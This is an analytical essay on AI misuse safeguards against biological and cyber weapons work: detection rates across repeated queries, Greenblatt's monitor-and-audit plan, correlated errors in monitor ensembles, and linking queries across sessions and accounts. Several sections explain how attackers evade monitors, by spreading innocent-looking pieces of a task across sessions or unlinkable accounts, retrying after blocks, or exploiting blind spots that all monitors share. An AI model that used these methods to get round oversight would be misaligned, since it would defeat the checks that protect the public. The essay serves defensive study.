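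### The cost of refusing biologists

Anyone who demands a near-zero miss rate also has to account for the people whom safeguards wrongly refuse. Redwood Research warns that it may be technically difficult to build a model that always refuses dangerous requests. A developer can get closer by refusing anything that resembles a dangerous request, but many of the requests refused this way would come from biologists and students. Anthropic's retrained classifiers wrongly blocked more of their questions.

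The shop's break-even formula gives the threshold for refusing a query. Suppose, using invented figures, that a useful answer is worth $10 to a legitimate biologist and that one in every million harmful queries that get through leads to a $100 billion catastrophe. Each harmful query that gets through then has an expected cost of $100,000. The break-even share is 10 ÷ (10 + 100,000), or about 1 in 10,000. The service should refuse any query more likely than that to be harmful, even though nearly all the people it refuses near the threshold are honest.

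If only one missed query in a billion leads to a catastrophe, the expected cost falls to $100 and the break-even share rises to about 9%, close to the 11% at which the shop refuses payments. So even when a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, how often to refuse depends on how much one missed query contributes to an attack.

Biologists could fairly object that $10 is too little. Some of their questions lead to vaccines and treatments, including defences against the outbreaks that the safeguards are meant to prevent. Koessler and colleagues make the related point that company revenue may not reflect benefits such as scientific advances.

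Developers can reduce this burden without weakening the safeguards for everyone. Anthropic, for instance, exempts some customers after vetting them. This helps a large research company more than a student or an independent scientist, who may have no institution to vouch for them. The vetting also becomes a safeguard, so a mistake in it could matter more than a classifier's mistake on one query.

### How many failures an attacker needs

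The "failure" in the premise that one failure is enough could mean an escaped attempt or a missed query. One escaped attempt can be enough for an attack, but that limits the escape rate per attempt. The argument limits the miss rate per query only if one missed query is enough, which is much harder to defend because Anthropic assumes that a non-expert needs dozens of queries.

A simple formula connects the rates:

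annual success frequency = attempts per year × escape rate × chance that an escaped attempt succeeds

Suppose, again with invented figures, that society will accept one successful attack in 10,000 years, ten people try each year, and one in ten of those who escape detection succeeds. If all ten escaped detection, one attack would succeed each year on average, so at most 1 in 10,000 people who try can be allowed to escape. This limit is far stricter than any in card fraud.

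If one missed query is enough, the miss rate can't exceed 1 in 10,000 either. If people could keep trying after a block, an attacker with 100 independent tries would have about 100 times the chance of success, so the miss rate would have to be about 1 in a million. Anthropic's classifiers blocked 98.3% of known jailbreaks, which would be far too few under these assumptions.

If an attempt needs many answers and any flagged query can end it, safeguards may be able to miss a much larger share of queries without letting more attempts escape.

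The argument therefore supports a very low annual frequency of success. How low the escape rate must be depends on how many people try and how many of them other barriers would stop. The miss rate per query has to be near zero only where one missed query can complete an attempt, which could happen if a skilled person lacks a single crucial answer or if an AI agent carries out a long task after one instruction. A universal jailbreak comes close to this case, but the attacker still has to ask for each answer and may be noticed while doing so.

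## How repeated queries give a weak detector many chances

An attempt that needs many answers from an AI gives the safeguards many chances to catch it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research based a plan for managing weapons misuse on this idea in *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs* (January 2024). In his main example, monitors that miss 95% of harmful queries still catch more than 99% of attempts.

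### Greenblatt's proposal

Greenblatt considers a small team without top experts that wants to make a biological weapon and would get stuck without help. He expects an AI system to help such a team by giving it the equivalent of many hours of advice that human experts would refuse to give, so he assumes that an attempt takes at least hundreds of queries. He says he is not a biosecurity expert, and that the right number depends on which steps in making the weapon are hard.

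Anthropic designed its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 around a similar assumption. It aimed them at "extended, end-to-end" work on CBRN weapons and at universal jailbreaks that let a user extract long chains of information. It did not intend them to stop jailbreaks that work on only some requests.

Greenblatt would first remove biology, especially virology and synthetic biology, from the training data of the company's general model. Biologists could use a separate service with a model trained on that material. This service might cost five times as much, which would discourage casual use and help pay for the monitoring. Users would have to submit identification, such as a passport, so prosecutors would know whom to charge.

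Several AI monitors, which Greenblatt calls an ensemble, would then score each query and answer for signs of weapons work or an attempted jailbreak. The monitors could be built on different models or receive different parts of an exchange, so that something that got past one might not get past the others. A monitor given less of the exchange is harder to attack but makes more mistakes, so the company has to compromise. Monitors might also receive the user's earlier queries and stated reason for wanting access.

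Human experts would read the queries the ensemble ranked most suspicious. Evidence of bioterrorism would lead to a ban and a referral to the FBI, and attempted jailbreaking alone would be enough for a permanent ban.

The experts can't read every query. If a subscriber sends 300 queries a month, reading them all at 15 seconds each would take 75 minutes. At $15 an hour, that would cost $18.75, nearly all of a $20 subscription. Reading one query in a thousand would cost about two cents, so slower and better-paid reviewers would still be affordable.

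In Greenblatt's example, the company can afford to have experts audit the most suspicious 0.1% of queries. A competent attacker needs 100 answers, and each harmful query has a 5% chance of being caught. The company then has a 99.4% chance of catching the attacker before the last answer.

Even a 5% detection rate requires monitors that are good at ranking queries. If they flag 0.1% of ordinary queries and 5% of harmful ones, a harmful query is 50 times as likely to reach an expert as an ordinary one. The expert also has to recognise it as harmful. If experts overlooked half of the harmful queries they read, the real detection rate would be 2.5% and about 8% of attempts would escape, up from 0.6%.

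### The formula behind the example

Let *q* be the chance that the safeguards catch any one harmful query, and *n* the number of queries an attempt needs. Each query has a chance of 1 − *q* of going unnoticed. If *q* is the same for every query and the outcomes are independent, all *n* go unnoticed with a probability of (1 − *q*)^*n*. This is the escape rate per attempt. The chance of catching the attempt at some point is therefore:

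1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

With *q* = 0.05 and *n* = 100, the escape rate is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%.

By the same formula, *q* must be at least 1 − *e*^(1/*n*) to keep the escape rate at or below *e*. The table gives this minimum for two escape rates. The stricter one, 1 in 10,000, is the limit from the earlier illustration, which assumed that ten people try each year, that one in ten of those who escape detection succeed, and that society would accept one successful attack in 10,000 years.

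| Queries an attempt needs | Detection per query for a 1% escape rate | Detection per query for a 0.01% escape rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.99% |
| 10 | 37% | 60% |
| 30 | 14% | 26% |
| 100 | 4.5% | 8.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.9% |

If an attempt needs 100 queries, a service can miss more than nine in ten harmful queries and still keep the escape rate to 0.01%. Cutting the escape rate from 1% to 0.01% requires only about twice the detection rate per query. For an attempt that needs one query, the same reduction requires the miss rate to fall a hundredfold.

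Repeated checks helped in at least one small test. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) describes a classifier for dangerous biological requests that judged each turn of a conversation without access to the previous ones. The test used 90 harmful conversations of four turns each, written to conceal their purpose in three known ways. The classifier caught 51.1% of them at the first turn and 97.8% by the third.

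If each turn had given the classifier an independent 51.1% chance of detection, it would have caught about 88% of the conversations by the third turn. It did better, probably because the later turns revealed more of what the user wanted. But the conversations followed templates, and nobody adapted them to this classifier. According to the paper, harmful content could still evade the classifier if it were spread thinly enough that no single turn looked harmful.

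### The attacker's luck and the defender's

In 1984 the Irish Republican Army (IRA) tried to kill the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, with a bomb in a Brighton hotel. She survived, and the IRA then told her that "we only have to be lucky once. You will have to be lucky always", according to the Irish Examiner's *Thatcher saved by signing one last document*. People often cite this line to explain why terrorism is so hard to defend against, and it supports the view that safeguards must almost never fail.

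The line describes an organisation that can fail and try again. The political scientist John Mueller reversed it for nuclear terrorism, as a 2011 Townhall column recounts. Terrorists attempting a nuclear attack need every step to go right, so a single failure is enough to save their intended victims. Each step also involves more people who might reveal the plot or back out.

Michael Levi developed the idea in his book *On Nuclear Terrorism*. Potter explains in *Using Murphy's Law Against Nuclear Terrorists* that, in Levi's account, terrorists must obtain a weapon, or obtain the material and build one, then deliver it and set it off. Defenders need to stop them at only one stage, so several weak layers can add up to a strong defence. If each of four layers stopped 30% of the plots that reached it, 24% of plots would get past all four.

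*Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (Bejtlich, 2009) describes both versions of the argument in computer security. In the defender's dilemma, an intruder needs to exploit only one victim to compromise an organisation. The intruder's dilemma is that the defender can start responding after detecting just one sign of the intruder. An intruder who spreads to more systems leaves more signs, so larger intrusions are more likely to be noticed.

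Both dilemmas can apply to the same system because repetition helps whichever side can fail and try again. Suppose each attempt to get past a filter has an independent 1% chance of success and failure has no consequences. After 100 attempts, the attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success. This is Greenblatt's formula with the attacker in the defender's place. Now suppose each attempt also has a separate 5% chance of getting the attacker permanently banned. The attacker's chance of succeeding before a ban falls to one in six, however long they keep trying.

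Bejtlich (2009), in *The Problem with Automated Defenses*, points out that automated defences are the easiest to penetrate because an intruder can try against them repeatedly. Someone has to respond to the failures. In Greenblatt's plan, the response is a ban and a referral. He wants users to get no sign that the monitors have detected them until they are banned, because otherwise they could adjust their queries and try again.

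This conflicts with blocking, because a user who is refused an answer learns that something gave them away. Greenblatt suggests that a service might reject the most suspicious 2% of queries, or send them to a weaker model, while experts audit only the top 0.2%. He concedes that this would let users experiment to some extent, though the company could watch for that and ban them too. Claude Fable 5 gives users the same kind of feedback, since it visibly switches to a weaker model when a classifier triggers.

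The chance of being caught may also deter some people from trying. Levi cites US estimates from 2004 that cocaine leaving South America for the United States had a 35% to 70% chance of arriving. Drug smugglers can absorb those losses and still make a profit because they send many shipments, but a group with a small supply of nuclear material may have only one shipment to lose. Potter says several analysts consider terrorist organisations, including al-Qaeda, cautious about operations that might fail. A would-be attacker who has to show a passport and knows that experts read suspicious queries might be similarly cautious, but these checks are less likely to deter someone who acts alone and doesn't weigh the odds carefully.

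### When many people try

A low escape rate protects a service less when many people try to misuse it. If 200 people try and each has a 0.6% chance of escaping detection, there is about a 70% chance that at least one does.

Greenblatt anticipates this objection and proposes that if more than three FBI investigations into attempts to build biological weapons with the company's models are open at once, the company must either shut down the biology service or make its detection substantially more reliable. In an earlier version of the proposal, he asked for the probability of failure to fall by a factor of five. For attempts of 100 queries, that would mean raising the chance of detecting each query from 5% to about 6.5%.

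The rule could work well because the company would normally catch many attackers before one escaped. At a 0.6% escape rate, it would catch about 168 attackers for each one that escaped. If attempts came one after another and each catch led to an investigation that stayed open, the chance that someone had escaped by the time the fourth investigation opened would be only about 2%.

The company would also notice a sudden wave of attempts quickly. If 200 people started at the same time and each sent five queries, about 45 of them would have at least one query caught. The company could then close the service while the others had only a few answers, provided its experts kept up with the queue.

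Counting open investigations has drawbacks. The FBI might not tell the company the outcome of a referral, and a closed investigation would drop out of the count even if the person had been dangerous. A company's own cases are a poor substitute. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that Anthropic described five cases of biological research that could also have aided weapons development, and banned accounts. Five is more than three, but a company can ban an account for ambiguous research without the FBI ever opening an investigation.

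The rule also assumes that the company can reliably estimate how many attackers there are from the number it catches. If some attackers can get around the monitors, they could finish without being counted.

### When the monitors have a blind spot

The formula treats each query as an independent chance to catch the attacker, but whatever hid the first query from the monitors may also hide the rest.

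If one attacker in ten had a method that the monitors never detect, and the other nine faced the usual 5% chance of detection per query, about 10.5% of attempts would escape detection over 100 queries. Over 1,000 queries, the rate would fall only to 10%, because more queries don't help to catch the attacker with the undetectable method. Out of 200 attempts of 100 queries each, about 21 would escape, compared with about one if every attacker faced the same 5% chance.

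The average detection rate can hide this problem. If half of attackers faced a 10% chance per query and the other half faced none, the average would still be 5%, but half of attempts would escape. A company that knew only the average could not tell whether its escape rate was 0.6% or 50%.

Greenblatt recognises that his plan fails if a user can jailbreak the main model while consistently evading the monitors. He hopes it will be very hard to beat every monitor in the ensemble without many practice attempts. Published attacks on detection systems often succeed at least half the time, but he expects the attackers in those tests could keep adjusting their methods. Under his plan, attackers would have to prepare elsewhere, for instance on openly available models, and hope the same methods worked against the actual monitors.

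How much an ensemble helps depends on whether its members make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine leading models from seven model families. In the main test, each model judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding, for example, whether the second followed from the first, and Kohli compared its answers with the majority view of 100 people. Individual models were wrong between 28% and 36% of the time. All nine were wrong together on 51 pairs, but this would have happened on fewer than one pair if their errors had been independent.

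Kohli expresses the overlap as a number of effective votes:

effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Here *k* is the number of models and *r* is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, the panel has about 2.2 effective votes. Adding more models with the same correlation cannot raise this above about 2.6.

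Kohli's panel decided by majority vote and was barely more accurate than its best member. A safety ensemble could instead send a query to an expert whenever any monitor flagged it, though this would cause more false alarms. It would then miss a dangerous query only if every monitor missed it. In Kohli's main test, all the models were wrong together on 5.1% of the pairs, much less often than the best single model was wrong. The additional models would therefore have helped under this rule, but only about as much as two or three independent ones.

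Kohli's test used general-purpose models and questions on which people often disagree, so its figures don't carry over directly to biology monitors. An obvious weapons query may be much easier to classify than those questions. But attackers look for mistakes that all the monitors share, which nobody did in the test.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when the models are individually accurate, and when they share a developer or an underlying design. A company that picked the best available monitors could therefore end up with several that miss the same things. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared two AI judges trained from the same base model in the same way, except for the random starting point. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, against an average of 0.24 between different models, and the second judge added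 only 0.11 of an effective vote. Greenblatt's suggestion of using different base models, including one less capable than the model users talk to, therefore looks more promising than retraining copies of one monitor.

Sometimes a check doesn't run. For eleven months, Anthropic left chats from roughly 50,000 contractors outside its blocking classifiers, The Next Web reports. Outside vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic said many vendors could not have screened out even the less capable kind of weapons-seeker it worries about. Anthropic fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse, according to a report carried by Webull, an investment platform. Bejtlich qualified his intruder's dilemma in the same way, since whether a defender can detect an intruder depends on how much the defender can see, and security teams often don't control that.

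### What the attacker learns before the first flag

Greenblatt's example counts an attempt as stopped if the company catches the user at any point before the hundredth query. This makes sense if the first 99 answers are useless without the last one. But if each answer brings the attacker closer to a weapon, it also matters how early the company catches them.

With a 5% chance of detection per query, an attacker would first be caught on the 20th query on average, and could already have about 19 answers by then. Half of attackers would be caught by their 14th query, but 36% would still be undetected after 20 queries and 8% after 50.

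These figures can be read as escape rates for attackers who need less help. If 30 answers were enough, 21% of attempts would escape detection. Cutting that to 1% would require the service to catch 14% of harmful queries. Greenblatt's 99.4% therefore depends heavily on how many queries an attacker needs. He says he is unsure of that number and accepts that the danger might come from far fewer queries than he expects. The estimate also depends on the company recognising that all the queries come from one person, which is harder if they are spread across several accounts.

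The order of the queries matters too. If the early ones cover background that a textbook would supply, the attacker loses access before reaching the difficult parts. But an attacker who already has the background could begin with the step that is holding them up, and the first 19 answers might then be more useful than the other 81.

Human review adds a delay. If an attacker sent ten queries a day and an expert took three days to reach the flagged one, the attacker could collect another 30 answers in the meantime. To limit this, Greenblatt would pause the accounts of users with many queries waiting for audit. That protects against someone who triggers several flags, but a person with a single flagged query could continue until an expert read it.

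Blocking some answers reduces how many an attacker collects before being banned. Suppose a classifier withheld half of the harmful answers at random, and each query still had a 5% chance of ending in a ban. An attacker would get about ten answers on average before the first ban, instead of 19. Collecting 100 answers would take about 200 queries, and the chance of avoiding a ban throughout would fall from 0.6% to well below 0.01%. A classifier with a 50% miss rate would be useless against someone who needed one answer and could keep asking, but it would make collecting 100 answers without a ban dozens of times less likely. The benefit would shrink if the attacker learned from each refusal how to avoid both the classifier and the monitors.

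A banned attacker keeps the answers they already have. Someone banned after 19 answers might give up, find another source or continue with what they know. This is why Greenblatt includes a referral to the FBI. His 99.4% is the chance of identifying the attacker in time to make that referral, and the authorities still have to act on it.

### Why cybercrime can have a loss rate

Thousands or tens of thousands of people already work as paid hackers, so Greenblatt thinks AI would mainly add to the harm from cybercrime by making their labour cheaper, and that enormous damage would take a huge number of queries. If a company wanted to keep damage below $100 million, he suggests, it might be enough to let no more than 100,000 cybercrime queries succeed.

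That is about $1,000 of damage per query. A company could estimate how many such queries get past its safeguards, multiply by the average damage and compare the result with its limit. Greenblatt proposes a similar approach for services that can't check every user's identity. If the likely damage reached a threshold, the company would add stricter measures, such as identity checks. He imagines experts auditing perhaps the most suspicious 0.01% of queries, a tenth of the share in his biology example.

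The same number of missed queries would be intolerable in biology. If each attempt takes 100 answers, 100,000 answers would be enough for 1,000 attempts. The average damage per query would also mean little, since nearly all the harm would come from the few attempts that ended in an attack.

With cybercrime, a company also has time to correct its mistakes. Greenblatt expects society to notice large-scale cybercrime before the damage becomes extreme, and then to restrict the AI services responsible. But a company might not learn that it had missed a biological attacker until the outbreak.

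Chemical weapons fall between the two. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that chemical attackers would probably need many smaller attacks to reach catastrophic levels of harm, which would provide "detection opportunities". Anthropic gives priority to biological weapons that could cause a pandemic, even if few people try to make them, because a single attack could do so much damage. Defenders may get more chances to detect chemical attackers after an attack succeeds, though people would already have died, while most of the useful chances to detect someone making a pandemic weapon come before the attack.

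So Greenblatt's argument makes missed queries tolerable again without making successful biological attacks any more acceptable. His biology plan has no equivalent of the $100 million limit. It lets 95% of an attacker's queries go undetected because the attacker needs many of them, and it becomes stricter after a handful of serious cases, before any attack has succeeded.

His distinction between biology and cybercrime may have weakened since 2024. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that technical skill no longer separated low-risk from high-risk users. The dangerous users differed in how they organised the work. According to WDBO, the company said in September 2026 that elaborate cyberattacks no longer required sophisticated skills and that even lone individuals could create new threats. If one person can now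 do damage that once took a skilled team, an average loss of $1,000 per query could conceal a few enormous losses, and a company would need to catch those attempts individually as well as manage the total.

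## Recognising one attempt across sessions and accounts

Greenblatt's company has a 99.4% chance of catching an attacker who sends 100 queries, provided it knows one person sent them all. Suppose the attacker sends each query from a different account and nothing connects the accounts. The monitors still catch 5% of harmful queries, so they flag about five of the hundred. But to the company, these look like five people who each asked one suspicious question. It can ban those five accounts, while the attacker carries on with the others.

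So repeated queries raise the chance of detection only if the company can tie them to one actor. Cross-session detection tries to do this by assessing a user's conversations together, within one account or across several. It would still be needed with a reliable identity check, because a single flag is very weak evidence against anybody, even when the company knows who owns the account.

### Why one flag proves little

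Dangerous users are so rare that most alarms are false. If 10 of a service's million accounts are dangerous, a monitor that flags 95% of dangerous accounts and 0.1% of legitimate ones will flag nine or ten dangerous accounts and about 1,000 legitimate ones. Under 1% of the flagged accounts would then be dangerous. For half of them to be dangerous, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000.

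Stefan Axelsson called this problem the base-rate fallacy in a 2000 paper on detecting intruders in computer networks. People commit the fallacy when they hear that a monitor catches 95% of attackers and conclude that a flagged user is probably an attacker.

A company could have experts review 1,000 accounts. At an hour per account, this would take one person about six months. Reporting all 1,000 accounts to the police would be much harder to defend, because it would mean reporting about 100 innocent people for each dangerous one.

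The 0.1% in this example is a false-alarm rate per account. Monitors often check queries one at a time, so false alarms accumulate over many queries, just as detections do. At 0.1% per query, a legitimate user who sends 1,000 queries has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once. A company that banned users after one flag would eventually ban most of its heaviest users.

Requiring more than one flag helps a lot. The table shows a hypothetical case in which every user sends 100 queries, 10 users in a million are attackers, and the monitor flags 5% of an attacker's queries and 0.1% of a legitimate user's.

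| Flags required | Legitimate users who reach that number | Attackers who reach it | Attackers among flagged users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 99.4% | 1 in 9,600 |
| 2 | 0.5% | 96% | 1 in 480 |
| 3 | 0.015% | 88% | 1 in 18 |

Waiting for a second flag lets about 3% more attackers escape and spares 95% of the legitimate users whom the company would otherwise have flagged. It also takes longer, because an attacker's second flag comes on the 40th query on average, while the first comes on the 20th.

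Linking accounts matters most when the company waits for a second flag before acting. If the attacker spreads the 100 queries evenly over 20 accounts that the company can't connect, the chance that at least one account collects two flags is 37%, compared with 96% if all the queries come from one account. A company that can't link accounts must either act on single flags, nearly all of which are false, or miss most attackers who spread their queries.

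### Wald's sequential test

Counting flags is a simple version of the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. After each observation, the tester calculates how much more likely that observation is under one hypothesis than under the other, and updates a running total. The tester stops when the total crosses an upper or lower limit. The limits depend on how many false alarms and misses the tester will accept.

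In the example, an attacker's query is 50 times as likely to be flagged (5%) as a legitimate user's (0.1%), so each flag multiplies the odds that the user is an attacker by 50. A legitimate user's query is slightly more likely to go unflagged, so each unflagged query lowers the odds by about 5%. The odds start at 1 to 100,000. Ignoring unflagged queries, they rise to 1 to 2,000 after one flag, 1 to 40 after two and slightly better than even after three. If the observations are independent and the tester knows both rates, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average than this one.

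An AI service can't use Wald's test unchanged. The test can end by clearing the suspect, but a user who has behaved well for months might begin an attempt tomorrow. The service could fix this by never letting the total fall below its starting value.

A harder problem is that false positive rates differ among legitimate users. If a virologist's ordinary work sets off the monitor on 2% of queries, that virologist has a 60% chance of two or more flags over 100 queries. The service should compare virologists with other virologists, but it can only do that if it knows which users are virologists.

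### What the company has to link

Linking can mean several things, and each needs different information.

| What the company links | What it needs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Messages in one session | The conversation so far | A monitor may judge each message alone |
| Sessions of one account | Stored logs or summaries | The logs expire, or a contract forbids keeping them |
| Several accounts | Payment, network and timing signals, or similar content | Strangers share networks and interests, and careful attackers leave few signals |
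| An account and a person | An identity check | The identity is stolen or borrowed, or belongs to a reseller |
| Use of several services | Information from other companies | Companies don't see each other's logs, and nobody may monitor an openly available model |

Linking the sessions of one account is the easiest improvement, and Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, show why it is useful. They gave nine AI models two harmful, non-biological tasks that an expert had divided into parts. The attack succeeded in 18.7% of runs when all the parts arrived in one message, 26% when they arrived one by one in the same conversation, and 37.4% when each arrived in a new session. Two of the models showed no meaningful rise. For the others, safeguards that assessed each session separately had less chance of detecting the harmful task that the parts formed together.

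Linking accounts is a familiar task in other industries. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a system that looks for fake reviewers by finding accounts that post at similar times and in similar language. But fake reviewers have to act together to be worth paying for, whereas someone collecting answers can use one account this week and another next month.

AI companies can link accounts when there is enough traffic. Anthropic accused Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, of relaying almost 300,000 requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in ten days, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). That is about 56 requests per account. The case is evidence that a company can trace thousands of accounts to one source, and that a well-organised actor can obtain that many. A weapons attempt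 of 100 queries would need very few accounts and would leave a much fainter pattern.

Many people can also share one account. A reseller buys access to a model and sells it to its own customers, and Anthropic found one such account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers. If the model's developer counts flags on a reseller's account, it adds together the false alarms from everyone who uses it, and the flags from an attacker's queries are a small part of the total.

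### Logs that nobody keeps

A company can link an attacker's queries only if it still has records of them. Anthropic's 30-day retention period for Claude Fable 5 is shorter than some of the attempts that developers worry about. If an attacker sent one query a day for 100 days, the logs would never hold more than 30 of them.

Some customers have zero data retention, meaning the provider does not store their conversations. A hospital or law firm may have good reasons to want this. The provider can still run a classifier on each query as it arrives, but a slower monitor or a human expert cannot review the conversations later.

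Summaries are a possible compromise. Isak and Dressman's proposed monitor, Magnet, keeps a list of the components of known attacks that each user has obtained. A repeated or harmless session adds nothing to the list. Magnet flags a user once their list contains a chosen share of the components of any one attack. In principle, a company could delete the conversations and keep only the list, which would reveal much less about the user's private life.

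The checklist would also give a reviewer less information, so the reviewer might have to decide whether to report someone without seeing what that person had asked. It covers only attacks that an expert thought to list. Its entries are never removed, so a biologist who uses the service for years may end up with a long checklist. Isak and Dressman also assume that an attacker uses only one user ID.

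### Monitors that remember each user

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested how much remembering earlier queries helps to detect misuse. They needed questions that strong models would refuse and weak models couldn't answer, since otherwise an attacker would have no reason to disguise the request. They generated 4,800 candidates and kept 50 in biology, along with some in cybersecurity. The harmful users in their test sent queries that each looked innocent but together helped to answer one of these questions. The legitimate users sent similar queries derived from questions that models readily answer.

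They scored the monitors by AUC, the chance that a monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5. A standard classifier that read one query at a time scored 0.60 on these disguised queries and 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised the scores to 0.76 and 0.89.

A simple memory of a user's latest queries worked well when about half of them were harmful, but failed when most were harmless, because the harmless queries pushed out the harmful ones. Brown and colleagues therefore had their monitor keep up to 30 of each user's most suspicious queries, however old, and judge them together. Users had sent between 10 and 400 queries each. With this memory, the trained classifier improved only from 0.76 to 0.79, but a larger general-purpose model improved from 0.71 to 0.86. The memory seems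 to help mainly when the model using it is good at connecting the queries.

Even an AUC of 0.86 is far too low for a service where 10 users in a million are dangerous. As an illustration that is not from the study, if the scores of harmful and harmless users followed bell curves of equal width, a monitor with that AUC would catch about 6% of harmful users at a false positive rate of 0.1%. In the study, large numbers of harmless queries still raised false positives considerably. The models tested are old, and a current one would probably do better.

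Giving a monitor more history doesn't always help it catch more attacks. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) compared several AI monitors on 26 attacks spread over several sessions. A monitor that judged each session alone caught 14. One that read the complete log caught 13, and it missed six that the first had flagged, because the suspicious parts were lost among everything else. The best monitor caught 19. Five attacks got past every monitor that relied only on a language model.

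Brown and colleagues assume that the company can trace all of a user's queries to one stable identifier. They acknowledge that attackers may use several accounts, but point out that each account may need its own payment method, that banks already have to verify their customers, and that switching between accounts may itself look unusual.

Identity checks on new accounts could give the company a second set of chances to detect an attacker. If an attacker needs 20 false identities and each has an independent 10% chance of exposing the attacker, the chance that at least one does is about 88%. The company gets almost none of this benefit if opening an account requires only an email address.

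### Linking requests by content alone

Another approach is to look for requests that seem to serve the same purpose, without trying to identify who sent them. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor designed for a service that has no reliable information about its users.

TwinGate represents each request as a point in a mathematical space. Its designers trained it to place requests that serve the same harmful aim close together, even when their topics differ. If a new request lands close enough to an earlier one, TwinGate blocks it. A separate model compares the literal meaning of requests, and when a request nearly repeats an earlier one, TwinGate reuses its earlier decision so that it doesn't suddenly block a common harmless question.

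The designers tested TwinGate on data from a collection of 3.62 million requests, which contained about 8,700 harmful aims divided into innocent-looking parts. TwinGate blocked at least one part of 77% of the harmful aims and fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. Two classifiers that read one request at a time caught far fewer harmful aims at the same false positive rate, and a monitor that read a window of recent requests blocked more than 10% of harmless ones. When the designers simulated attackers who adapted to TwinGate, including some who knew its full design, at most 18% of attacks succeeded.

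They also measured what happens when the monitor waits for more evidence:

| Earlier requests that must match | Harmful aims interrupted | Average position of the first blocked request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 2.65 |
| 2 | 73% | 3.40 |
| 3 | 51% | 4.11 |

Waiting for more evidence is riskier here than in the example with 100 queries, where requiring a third flag lowered detection only from 96% to 88%. An attack of a few requests can be over before that evidence accumulates.

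A false positive rate of 0.2% per request is low for a classifier, but someone who sends 100 harmless requests would have about an 18% chance of at least one block. That is tolerable if the only consequence is a refused answer. TwinGate can't do much more than refuse, since it doesn't identify who is sending the requests. Greenblatt's plan depends on bans and referrals, which both require identifying a person.

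A large AI company could probably afford enough memory to keep a month of requests. One 40-gigabyte graphics processor could hold about 6 million requests, which covers 100 minutes at 1,000 requests a second, the rate in the designers' storage test. But TwinGate could merge similar old requests and work almost as well with room for a quarter of the traffic. If that held at larger scale, a month of requests would need about 108 such processors. The designers accept that keeping requests forever would conflict with users' privacy.

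*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that groups conversations with similar content from different accounts as they arrive. When a group has collected enough conversations with moderate suspicion scores, a language model reads them together. In tests on cybersecurity tasks, this caught multi-account attacks about 30% earlier than a standard monitor did, and it caused almost no delay for about 99% of traffic.

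It also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers gave themselves away by reusing variations of the same one on different accounts.

The monitor's advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew. The tests used 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, whereas the imaginary service above has 100,000 legitimate users for each dangerous one.

### When separate accounts share their answers elsewhere

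All these monitors look for signs that requests belong together. In August 2026, Sun, Zhao and colleagues asked in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* what a monitor can determine without such signs. The lead author had also led the work on TwinGate.

Three accounts might each ask for a different piece of a harmful task, when legitimate users often ask for the same pieces. The accounts could belong to three strangers, or to one person who puts the answers together on a private computer. If every message, time and account detail is the same in both cases, no monitor that works from those records can distinguish them, however intelligent it is, because the records don't show whether the accounts belong to one person.

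The monitor can then stop attacks only by also refusing legitimate users. To stop one task at the lowest cost, it should block whichever necessary piece the fewest legitimate users want. Let *D* be the number of legitimate requests it would have to block to stop every task this way, and *B* the number it is willing to block on average. If attackers get one try at each piece, the lowest success rate that the monitor can guarantee for every task is:

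success rate = 1 − *B* ÷ *D*

A company willing to block a tenth of *D* can therefore limit attackers to a 90% success rate, and no monitor can achieve a lower rate under these conditions.

Sun and colleagues tested this with 91 cybersecurity programming tasks that AI models refuse to do as a whole. The tasks consist of 365 pieces, and the researchers assembled 11,393 legitimate requests for the same pieces. They allowed a monitor to block at most 1% of those requests and at most 0.5% of unrelated ones. Then they tried ten policies, including one that blocked nothing.

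Among the monitors that a company could build and that stayed within both limits, the best still let 97.6% of attacks succeed on the first attempt. TwinGate and a version of Brown and colleagues' 2026 monitor stopped none. When TwinGate was set to meet only the 1% limit, it blocked 43% to 63% of unrelated requests. TwinGate did far better in its own tests, which didn't include legitimate users asking for exactly the same pieces.

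Two imaginary monitors help to explain the failure. Both stopped every attack. The first was given the exact piece each request would supply and kept a single tally for the whole service, but it also blocked 22% of the legitimate requests for those pieces. The second was told who would combine the answers, and it blocked nobody except the attackers.

Attacks are much easier to stop when a monitor can recognise regular customers. If legitimate requests for a piece keep coming from the same established accounts and the attacker uses new ones, the monitor can treat the new ones as suspicious. The researchers calculated that it could then stop every attack while blocking about 0.8% of legitimate requests, compared with 17.5% if legitimate users also arrived through new accounts. But when attackers could try again, their success rate rose to 37% with two attempts and 92% with sixteen.

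This is strong evidence that better reading of requests can't replace knowing who sends them. It is less clear how much it tells us about biological weapons, because the tasks were synthetic and every piece had to be something that a monitor would allow on its own. Some steps towards a weapon may look suspicious by themselves, and few legitimate users may need them. When the researchers included only one legitimate request for each attack request, one monitor limited attackers to a 40% success rate on the first attempt, though this rose to 84% with five attempts.

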